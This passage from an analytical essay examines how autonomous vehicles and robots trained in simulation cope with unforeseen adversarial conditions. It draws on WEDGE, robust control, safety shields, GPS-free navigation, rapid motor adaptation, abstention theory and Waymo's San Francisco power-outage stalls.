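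Wang and Liu's results in *Overcooked* suggest how narrow self-play can be. The ordinary policy in the table learned by controlling both cooks, and a few onions in unusual places could disable it, perhaps because neither cook had ever left them there. They also tested a policy trained with partners of different skill, taken from three stages in the training of each of four other policies. It resisted the altered kitchens significantly better before the extra practice, although both kinds of policy remained vulnerable afterwards. Variety among the partners seems to help, as variety in the levels did in the Procgen games. These kitchens contained no hostile cooks, so they test how well self-play prepares a policy for unfamiliar surroundings, not for a malicious driver.

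### Building worlds around one policy's weaknesses

A fleet that already has a trained policy can use that policy's failures as the starting point for new simulated conditions. *From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method called WEDGE. The task was to find a named object, such as a bowl or a laptop, in a simulated house. WEDGE works in five steps.

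1. Run the policy in many houses and record where it succeeds and fails.
2. Give a language model 15 successes and 15 failures, described by measurements such as the number of rooms and the length of the shortest path. The model proposes a feature that might explain the difference and writes a short program to calculate it.
3. Check the feature against all the recorded trips, by comparing success in the third with the lowest values and the third with the highest.
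4. Take the feature with the largest gap and make new training houses that have it, by moving the object, the starting point or the walls.
5. Run the policy five times in each house, and train only on houses where it succeeds two or three times.

The main weakness of DD-PPO, a policy trained in houses from the same simulator, was objects that were hard to see. Its success rate differed by 28.5 percentage points between the easiest and hardest thirds. The main weakness of the other two policies was routes on which the object was out of sight most of the way. Zhang and colleagues compared training with WEDGE to the same amount of training on random houses and on houses chosen only because the policy had failed there.

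| Policy | Test houses | Before | Random houses | Hard houses | WEDGE, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DD-PPO | ProcTHOR | 82.1% | 82.3% | 82.4% | 85.6% |
| Uni-NaVid | ProcTHOR | 51.6% | 46.6% | 53.1% | 55.7% |
| Uni-NaVid | HM3D | 69.2% | 67.1% | 69.0% | 73.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | ProcTHOR | 41.0% | 40.7% | 41.8% | 44.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | HM3D | 57.9% | 58.0% | 60.9% | 64.2% |

WEDGE builds its houses in the ProcTHOR simulator. HM3D is a separate collection of 3D environments. The researchers couldn't change the parameters of Gemini, a general model, so they gave it a worked example instead.

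DD-PPO had stopped improving on random houses, and even choosing houses where it failed added almost nothing. WEDGE reduced the failure rate by about a fifth, from 17.9 to 14.4 percent. The rate had already fallen to 14.6 percent after the first round, so the extra round doesn't explain the advantage. The test had 1,550 episodes, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Gemini's tests had only 300 each, and its gain of about three points in ProcTHOR could easily be luck.

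WEDGE also needed half as many candidates and simulated runs of the policy as a search without a diagnosis to collect the same number of difficult object placements. That search tried about 8,400 candidates and ran the policy 42,000 times.

In the last step, Zhang and colleagues discard houses where the policy succeeds at most once in five attempts, because those attempts rarely produce anything to learn from. For DD-PPO, training on the 668 houses that passed this filter worked slightly better than training on all 4,215 with the diagnosed weakness. For Uni-NaVid, raising the share of the hardest episodes from about 12 to 25 percent lowered success. The filter makes sense for training, but an opponent would choose the houses that WEDGE discards. Several rounds of training might improve the policy enough for it to learn from those houses. After two rounds, however, DD-PPO had nearly stopped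 improving, and hard-to-see objects were still its main weakness.

### What a simulator can't express

All of these methods search a space of worlds that someone has defined. Domain randomisation draws from chosen ranges, and a learned opponent makes permitted moves. The minimax-regret guarantee covers only worlds in the specified space. WEDGE lets a language model suggest weaknesses, but the model must build them from a fixed list of measurements. If the policy fails whenever a mirror faces the door and no measurement on the list records mirrors, WEDGE can't identify that weakness directly.

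If none of the delivery simulator's 20 factors is a projector that casts a false pedestrian onto the road, searching all 95 trillion combinations wouldn't produce one. The hard part is thinking of the projector before an opponent does. Adding it as a twenty-first factor would take little effort, and the 50-trip plan would cover every pair that includes it without extra trips, because the grid has room for 36 factors.

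A generative world model loosens this limit. It is a neural network that learns from recordings to predict what a vehicle's sensors will show next, given the vehicle's actions. Engineers can use these predictions as a simulator in which to train a policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues list such models among the tools that let researchers train in a very wide range of situations. Because nobody has to program each object by hand, the model may produce combinations that no designer thought of.

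The generator is also trained on a limited set of recordings. If none of them shows a vehicle sliding on wet clay, it still has to predict how one slides, and the prediction may look convincing but be wrong. A policy trained on wrong predictions could learn to steer the wrong way. The generator is then in the same position as the learner that never encountered the ditch, so premise 2 applies to it as well as to the policy.

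Physical accuracy and the reward matter in hand-built simulators too. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward remains correct in the unusual worlds the search finds. It is easy to check whether a mouse in a maze has reached the cheese, but when a sign directs a delivery vehicle off the road, someone has to decide whether obeying it was right before the simulator can reward the policy for it.

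### Whether broad training carries over

Defenders of simulation can reply that a policy doesn't need to train against every trick. If enough variety in training teaches it general habits, such as slowing down whenever the camera and laser scanner give conflicting readings, the simulator's limits matter much less.

There is good evidence that training can carry over to places outside the simulator's range. WEDGE built all its houses in ProcTHOR, yet both policies tested in HM3D improved there. Uni-NaVid's original training in HM3D partly explains its improvement. It doesn't explain Gemini's rise from 57.9 to 64.2 percent, though that result comes from a small test. Jiang reports that policies trained by regret-based methods did significantly better in environments they had never practised on, including mazes and racetracks. NavDP also succeeded among the unfamiliar cylinders and cubes.

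Nobody chose those test environments to make the particular policy fail, so the results only show how it handles new environments that are not hostile. A policy that improves on average across new houses may still get lost every time in a few of them.

Wang and Liu's simulated kitchens are a small test of whether protection against one kind of attack carries over to another. Some protection did carry over. Training with RADIAL, which did not include misplaced onions, raised the cooks' average score under that attack from 18 to 44. But it also lowered their score in a normal kitchen by a third, and cooks trained with BAT, which did include misplaced objects, scored 164 under the same kind of attack.

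On this evidence, training in a simulator helps far more when it includes the kind of attack the system will later face than when it includes only a different kind. The comparison comes from only one game and one rival method. Broader training might carry over better to new attacks, although slightly altered attacks kept beating the defended Go programs.

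## Coping with attacks that training did not cover

A vehicle that starts to slide has to steer the same way whether the road is icy or somebody has poured oil on it. There are far fewer ways to slide than causes of sliding, so a policy might cope with an unforeseen attack by dealing with its effects. This is the most serious objection to the second half of premise 5, that no known way of generalising from the corpus closes the gap. Engineers have pursued this approach by building machines that tolerate any push below a certain size, work out their position from several sources, adapt within a second to unfamiliar ground, or take no action when uncertainty is too high.

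### Any push below a certain size

Robust control is a branch of engineering that designs controllers to keep a machine safe against every disturbance up to a stated size. Suppose a delivery vehicle has half a metre to spare on each side of its lane. Let x be its distance in metres to the right of the centre. Once a second, the controller measures x and steers back half of that distance, while some disturbance w pushes the vehicle sideways:

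next x = x − 0.5x + w = 0.5x + w

If w never exceeds 0.2 in either direction, a vehicle that starts within 0.4 metres of the centre stays within 0.4 metres, because 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.4. The proof uses only the size of w, so engineers don't need to list every possible cause, which is impossible under premise 4. The proof covers crosswinds, soft tyres, a shove from another vehicle and causes that nobody has thought of, even if an opponent picks the worst push every second.

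The size of the pushes does need a limit. Half a metre of room on each side allows for pushes of up to 0.25 metres. An opponent who can push the vehicle 0.3 metres each second moves it 0.3, then 0.45, then 0.525 metres from the centre, so it leaves its lane after three seconds. If engineers prepare this controller for pushes of 0.4 metres, the vehicle needs 0.8 metres on each side and can't use the lane. Steering back harder would help, but a vehicle can only move sideways so far in a second.

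An opponent can also get the vehicle off the road without pushing it, for example by repainting the lane markings so that the software places the vehicle 0.6 metres left of its true position. The controller steers right by half the measured error at each step, so the vehicle again moves to 0.3, 0.45 and 0.525 metres, this time right of centre. Meanwhile the measured distance from the centre shrinks from 0.6 metres to 0.3, 0.15 and 0.075, so the vehicle appears to be settling into the middle of its lane as it moves toward the ditch.

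The proof can also allow for false measurements, but only up to a limit. If pushes can reach 0.2 metres, this controller can tolerate measurement errors of up to 0.1 metres. A false marking may cause a much larger error, and a false satellite signal can put the measured position in another town.

### Checking what a learned policy proposes

Engineers can give a learned policy the same kind of protection by adding a safety shield, a program that checks each action before the vehicle carries it out. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, set out the usual rule. Let F(s, a) be the set of all states that could follow action a in state s. Count a state as safe if a fallback controller can keep the vehicle out of danger from there on. Then

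action taken = a, if every state in F(s, a) is safe

action taken = the fallback controller's choice, otherwise

Under this rule, a vehicle that starts in a safe state stays in safe states. Under premise 3, an opponent does damage by making rare outcomes common. He gains nothing by doing so here, because the rule does not depend on how likely each outcome is.

But F has to include every outcome that can occur. If it omits the possibility of the road collapsing under the vehicle, the shield may approve an action that drops the vehicle into a hole. Jin and colleagues assume that a correct F and a fallback controller are already available, so their proof doesn't solve the problem of unforeseen attacks.

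A shielded vehicle may also stay safe but never reach its destination, for example because it keeps moving back and forth in front of an obstacle. Jin and colleagues reduced this problem by simulating the next few steps with the shield in place and choosing the safe action that led to the best simulated result. In small grid worlds, their method handled differences between training and deployment conditions without further training, and looking only a few steps ahead could be enough to find the best path.

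### Finding the way without satellites

A false satellite position does less harm if the vehicle has other ways to estimate where it is. Inertial navigation starts from a known position and adds up the movements that accelerometers and gyroscopes sense. It uses no outside signal, so a jammer can't block it, but small errors accumulate into what engineers call drift. An accelerometer that reads 0.001 metres per second squared too high, about a ten-thousandth of gravity, puts the estimate off by

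½ × 0.001 × 600² = 180 metres

after ten minutes.

Visual-inertial odometry estimates movement by combining inertial sensor readings with comparisons of successive camera images. Engineers usually state its drift as a percentage of the distance travelled. A drift of 0.5 percent comes to 100 metres on the twenty-kilometre delivery run and 500 metres after 100 kilometres. *ScanEagle Secondary Controller* (Monarrez, Lukefahr and Morishita, 2021) notes that a drone without GPS needs position fixes from some other source to reduce inertial errors. A delivery vehicle could get such a fix by recognising a bridge or a junction.

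A second position estimate also limits what a spoofer can achieve. Suppose the vehicle's own estimate never drifts by more than 0.5 percent of the distance travelled, so ten kilometres after the last landmark it is at most 50 metres out. If the satellite receiver gives a position 300 metres from that estimate, the software can reject it without knowing anything about the transmitter. A careful spoofer would keep the false position within 50 metres of the vehicle's estimate, so the position the vehicle accepts would be at most 100 metres from the true one. That error is far too large for staying in a lane, but the vehicle might still stay on the right road.

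The US Naval Postgraduate School and the company Rhoman Aerospace have tried visual-inertial odometry over the sea, which is particularly difficult because the waves move as well as the drone. Chip.pl, a Polish technology site, reports that a ScanEagle drone flew for six hours a few kilometres from land, near San Clemente Island in California. The researchers simulated the loss of GPS and of the link to the operator, and the drone still reached its waypoints. Rhoman says that its system drifted by less than 0.5 percent of the distance flown.

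That figure is a company claim, and Chip.pl points out that there are no detailed measurements to support it. The developers also didn't say how much of the six hours the drone flew without GPS, or give detailed results for night flights, heavy rain or rough seas.

In October 2026, the US Navy announced that a drone had landed on a pitching ship without GPS or a pilot. According to the Navy's text, reproduced in Eurasia Review's *US Navy Demonstrates Successful Drone Ship Landing Without GPS*, the drone's camera recognised the ship's shape and its software predicted how the deck would move, replacing radar and deck equipment worth millions of dollars. The text gives neither a success rate nor the state of the sea. The Navy named neither the aircraft nor the ship, and testing on fleet platforms is still to come, according to The Vanguard USA's *Navy drone lands on a moving ship without GPS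 or a pilot*.

A vehicle can also use the Earth's magnetic field to find its position. New Atlas' *Quantum compass takes flight on Northrop’s Lumberjack drone* describes a flight test in which a drone matched its measurements of the field to a stored map. The manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, says nobody can jam or spoof the system because it relies on a natural field. That is plausible at altitude, because a magnet's field weakens with the cube of distance, but on the ground an opponent could distort the measurements by putting a large magnet beside the road.

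These projects address the loss of satellite signals, the most familiar attack on navigation, and don't require training a policy on any particular jammer. They are less reassuring about an opponent who attacks whatever replaces those signals, which he could do by filling the harbour with smoke or disguising the ship. Having several sources of position protects a vehicle only if the same attack can't disable them all, and smoke blinds both a visual odometer and a camera used to find landmarks. A vehicle with an exact position may also still obey a false sign, as in the CHAI experiments.

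### Adapting within a second

Software can brake earlier when it detects that the brakes are slowing the vehicle less than usual, even if it has not identified the cause, such as a load of wet sand. In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) gave a four-legged robot a similar ability, which they call rapid motor adaptation.

They first trained a walking policy by reinforcement learning in a simulator. The policy received data on the robot's own movements and a summary of the conditions, such as the friction of the ground, the load on the robot's back and the strength of its motors. A network reduced 17 such values to eight numbers, and learned to keep the information that helped the robot walk.

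A real robot can't measure most of these conditions directly. Kumar and colleagues therefore trained a second network, the adaptation module, to estimate the eight numbers from the last half-second of movements and commands. When a leg doesn't move as commanded, the difference is evidence about the ground or the load. On the robot, the module updates its estimate ten times a second, and the policy outputs new joint positions 100 times a second.

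The module trained on walks that used its own estimates, which were poor at first. Its training data therefore included the stumbles its mistakes caused, much as Ross and Bagnell recommended for imitation learning.

In simulated tests, the conditions changed about once a second on average and ranged slightly beyond those in training.

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Policy that receives the true conditions | 76.2% |
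| Rapid motor adaptation | 73.5% |
| One policy trained to tolerate the whole range | 62.4% |
| Policy with a module that estimates friction, load and so on directly | 56.5% |
| Rapid motor adaptation with the module switched off | 52.1% |
| Policy that adapts by practising in the new conditions | 41.7% |

Rapid motor adaptation did almost as well as a policy that received the true conditions. The method that adapted through practice did worst because it needed 40,000 samples, and conditions changed again before it could use them.

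The real robot walked on sand and mud without failing. It got down a flight of stairs on a hiking trail in 70 percent of trials and crossed piles of cement and pebbles in 80 percent. With plastic wrapped around its feet, it crossed oily plastic in 90 percent. The simulator had contained no stairs, vegetation or sinking ground. The robot also carried 12 kilograms, equal to its own weight, although training loads had gone no higher than six. Many of the indoor comparisons rest on only five trials each, but luck is unlikely to explain the whole pattern across such a range of surfaces.

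The robot had trained on low friction, though not on oil-covered plastic. Kumar and colleagues write that the situations in training should encompass what the robot will meet. Their method therefore still depends on coverage of effects, which engineers can achieve much more easily than coverage of causes. This is a weakness in the argument from premise 4, since an opponent with a thousand ways to make a road slippery may be no more successful than an opponent with one.

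An attacker would do better to cause an effect outside the range covered in training, or to make the change too sudden. Kumar and colleagues report that larger disturbances, such as a sudden drop on a staircase, sometimes made the robot fail. A delivery vehicle travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about seven metres in half a second, so if someone pours oil on a tight bend, the vehicle may be off the road before an estimate based on the last half-second reflects the loss of grip.

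### Working out an unfamiliar task

Eight numbers can describe slippery ground, but a vehicle needs more than that to decide what to do when a ferry has replaced a closed bridge. General models, trained on very broad collections of text and images, have become much better at working out unfamiliar tasks of this sort.

ARC-AGI-3 tests that ability with small interactive games that come without instructions, so players have to discover what the controls do and how to win. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, says people can solve all of the games. Leading models scored below 1 percent at its release in March 2026, but newer models have done much better. Scores had already risen quickly on the foundation's original test, ARC-AGI-1, which uses puzzles made of coloured grids. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 5 percent on it in 2024, and by December of that year a preview of the company's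 o3 model had reached 87.5 percent with a very large amount of computation. OpenAI had trained o3 on some of the public puzzles, but the test used different ones.

Anyone who defends premise 5 on the ground that machines can't handle tasks they haven't practised now has to explain these gains.

The gains are less relevant to driving on a hostile road. No opponent in the games watches how the model plays and changes the rules to defeat it. The model doesn't have to control anything physical, and the games wait for its next move, whereas a vehicle keeps moving while its software computes. A player can find out what a button does by pressing it, but a convoy that tests a track for mines by driving along it can't try again if it hits one. Learning from each successful attack, as in Montasser and colleagues' live-attacker model, would help only the vehicles that come later.

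### Refusing to answer

Abstaining is easier for a policy than adapting, because it only has to recognise when its decisions are unreliable and then stop, land or ask for help. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) proved that abstaining can protect a classifier against an opponent who can choose any test cases, however different they are from the training examples.

1. The learner trains a rule on n labelled examples from ordinary conditions.
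2. The opponent, who knows the rule, the examples and the learning method, chooses n new cases.
3. The learner looks at all the new cases, without their right answers, and decides which ones to refuse.

Let d be the VC dimension of the set of rules that the software could learn. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the learner can keep both the share of new cases it gets wrong and the share of ordinary cases it refuses below

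√(d/n)

For d = 20, getting both below 1 percent takes roughly 200,000 examples, compared with about 2,000 if the new cases came from the same source as the old ones. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the square root is unavoidable, so the extra examples are necessary when facing an arbitrary opponent.

Several rules may fit all the training examples but differ on other cases. The software therefore searches for a second rule that agrees with the trained one on the training examples but contradicts it on many of the new cases. It makes no prediction for any new case on which the two disagree, then repeats the search until it finds no more such rules.

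At the ford, for example, the recorded crossings narrowed the cut-off depth to a range of about two centimetres. The water is seldom in that range on ordinary days. If an opponent uses his sluice to put it there every time, the software will always refuse to cross.

A learner that may refuse to classify some cases, and that can look at the new cases together, can learn any class of rules with finite VC dimension. This includes cut-offs on a continuous scale, which Montasser and colleagues proved that a learner without these abilities cannot learn if it must withstand every conceivable perturbation set.

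### How often it may refuse

A policy that always refuses never makes a mistake, so the guarantee is only useful if refusals are rare. Goldwasser and colleagues limit them as follows:

refusals in use ≤ refusals in ordinary conditions + distance

The distance here is the largest amount by which any set of cases differs in probability between ordinary conditions and use. It is 0 if every set is equally likely in both, and 1 if the two have no cases in common. In a support shift the distance can reach 1, and the policy may then refuse every case. Goldwasser and colleagues consider this unavoidable, because in some situations a learner should refuse most of the cases it gets. At the ford, the opponent can stop every delivery by keeping the water in the gap.

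The guarantee also depends on seeing a large batch of new cases before answering any of them. An office that screens images overnight can collect such a batch, but a vehicle at the water's edge has to decide before it has seen the next day's depths. Goldwasser and colleagues mention earlier work on learners that must decide one case at a time, which cannot learn even very simple sets of rules.

The right answers also have to stay the same between training and use, and some rule in the set has to be right about every case. If the best available rule errs on a share η of cases, no method can guarantee a rate of errors and refusals below about √η, up to a constant factor. For η = 1 percent, that is around 10 percent.

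### San Francisco in the dark

Waymo's taxis can abstain by asking a remote employee for help. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025), and many traffic lights went dark. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation before crossing. They got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

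Waymo (2026) later told California's utilities regulator that 829 of its vehicles had been in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. For the first few hours, dark traffic signals caused no notable trouble. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual volume, answers came late, and some taxis waited at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

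Over the whole period, the vehicles made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The vehicle drove on by itself after more than 96 percent of these, and some had ordinary causes such as a queue at a merge, so the total overstates how often the policy was stuck. The SFCTA, San Francisco's transportation authority, counts at least 63 vehicles that someone had to retrieve by hand. At least three got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

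CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that about 70 people are on duty at any time to help Waymo's entire fleet. It also reports that the taxis lost their mobile connection, but Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests. Both may have contributed to the delays.

When taxis request help more often, much of a fleet can end up standing still. In an invented example, 70 helpers take one minute over each request, so they can answer 70 a minute. If 829 taxis each ask once an hour, about 14 requests arrive each minute, which the helpers can easily handle. If every taxi asks after each five minutes of driving, the helpers can keep only 350 taxis moving at any given moment, since 350 / 5 = 70, and the other 479 stand still.

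On an ordinary day, taxis run into trouble at different times, so a small staff can look after a large fleet. The power cut caused trouble for hundreds of them at once, even though no opponent was involved and their training and design covered traffic lights that had lost power. An opponent could try to get the same result by making many vehicles uncertain how to proceed at the same time.

Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a vehicle has not reached a safe fallback if it simply pauses in an active traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't. He also calls for emergency planning that allows for lost communications and overwhelmed helpers. Phil Koopman wants regulators to go further and demand proof that robotaxis would cope with an earthquake, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*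 (2026).

Waymo has since addressed the cause of the December failure by adding an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to tell its vehicles that a district has lost power. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) describes gridlock involving Waymo's vehicles during the city's Fourth of July celebrations. The mayor then asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies.

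### When an opponent wants the vehicle to stop

An attacker can keep supplies from reaching a building site without making the vehicle crash. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) looked for harmless-looking objects that would make a driving system give up. They excluded objects that blocked the road, since stopping for those is correct. They tested three planning programs from Apollo and Autoware, two publicly available driving systems.

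They found nine weaknesses. Eight could prevent the vehicle from reaching its destination, and seven of those could make it stop permanently. In simulation, cardboard boxes or parked bicycles entirely off the road stopped the vehicle on an empty street.

One weakness in Apollo came from a safety margin. The program was set for a vehicle 2.11 metres wide and kept 0.4 metres clear of every obstacle beside it. If a lane is 2.9 metres wide and has a box just outside each edge, the two margins leave only 2.1 metres, so the program treats the lane as blocked. The vehicle would actually fit with almost 40 centimetres to spare on each side.

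People wrote these planning rules by hand, so their weaknesses don't show what a learned policy would do. But the weaknesses come from a preference for stopping whenever there is doubt, and abstention adds that same preference to a learned policy. Wan and colleagues also describe a Waymo vehicle that was delayed for more than ten minutes by traffic cones that weren't blocking its way. It requested remote help twice, which made matters worse, and a crew had to come out.

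Smaller margins would let the vehicle get past the boxes but would leave less room for sideways pushes. To choose a margin, engineers must decide how much worse a collision is than a late delivery. A collision is clearly worse than late groceries, so stopping is a good defence for a grocery delivery vehicle, even against a hostile stranger. But stopping may be the most dangerous action available to a convoy in an ambush, and an aircraft can't stop at all.

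### People learn from finite experience too

Human drivers have also driven on only a finite number of roads, and no instructor has shown them every trick an attacker might use. Yet some of them get supplies through hostile country, so finite experience by itself doesn't make such navigation impossible.

People also seem to generalise where the defended Go programs failed to, since slight variations on the ring attack hardly trouble them. People can also adjust their walking to soft ground, heavy loads and sprained ankles without training separately for each, and Kumar and colleagues took their problem from this ability. These examples are strong evidence against the claim that no future method could work, because people already cope to some extent.

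Engineers can't learn how to build such a learner just from the example of people. A new driver already has years of experience of moving around and some idea of why a stranger might want to deceive them. If a sign points into a ditch, they can wonder who put it there. Nobody knows how much of that ability a machine could get from more training data of the current kind, so premise 5 still stands as a claim about known methods.

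People are not reliable against opponents either. In Ukraine, decoys confused human operators as well as software, and even highly skilled pilots often failed without guidance software. Neither people nor machines can guarantee success, but people's record suggests that a machine might succeed often enough to be useful. It would probably be harder to train for this than for an ordinary delivery route, just as armies need more than an ordinary driving test to prepare their drivers for an ambush.

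Human drivers also differ from one another, so a trick that fools one may not fool the next, and an opponent can't buy a copy of a particular driver to practise on. A fleet's vehicles usually share one policy, so a trick that an opponent perfects on a single captured vehicle may work on all the others.
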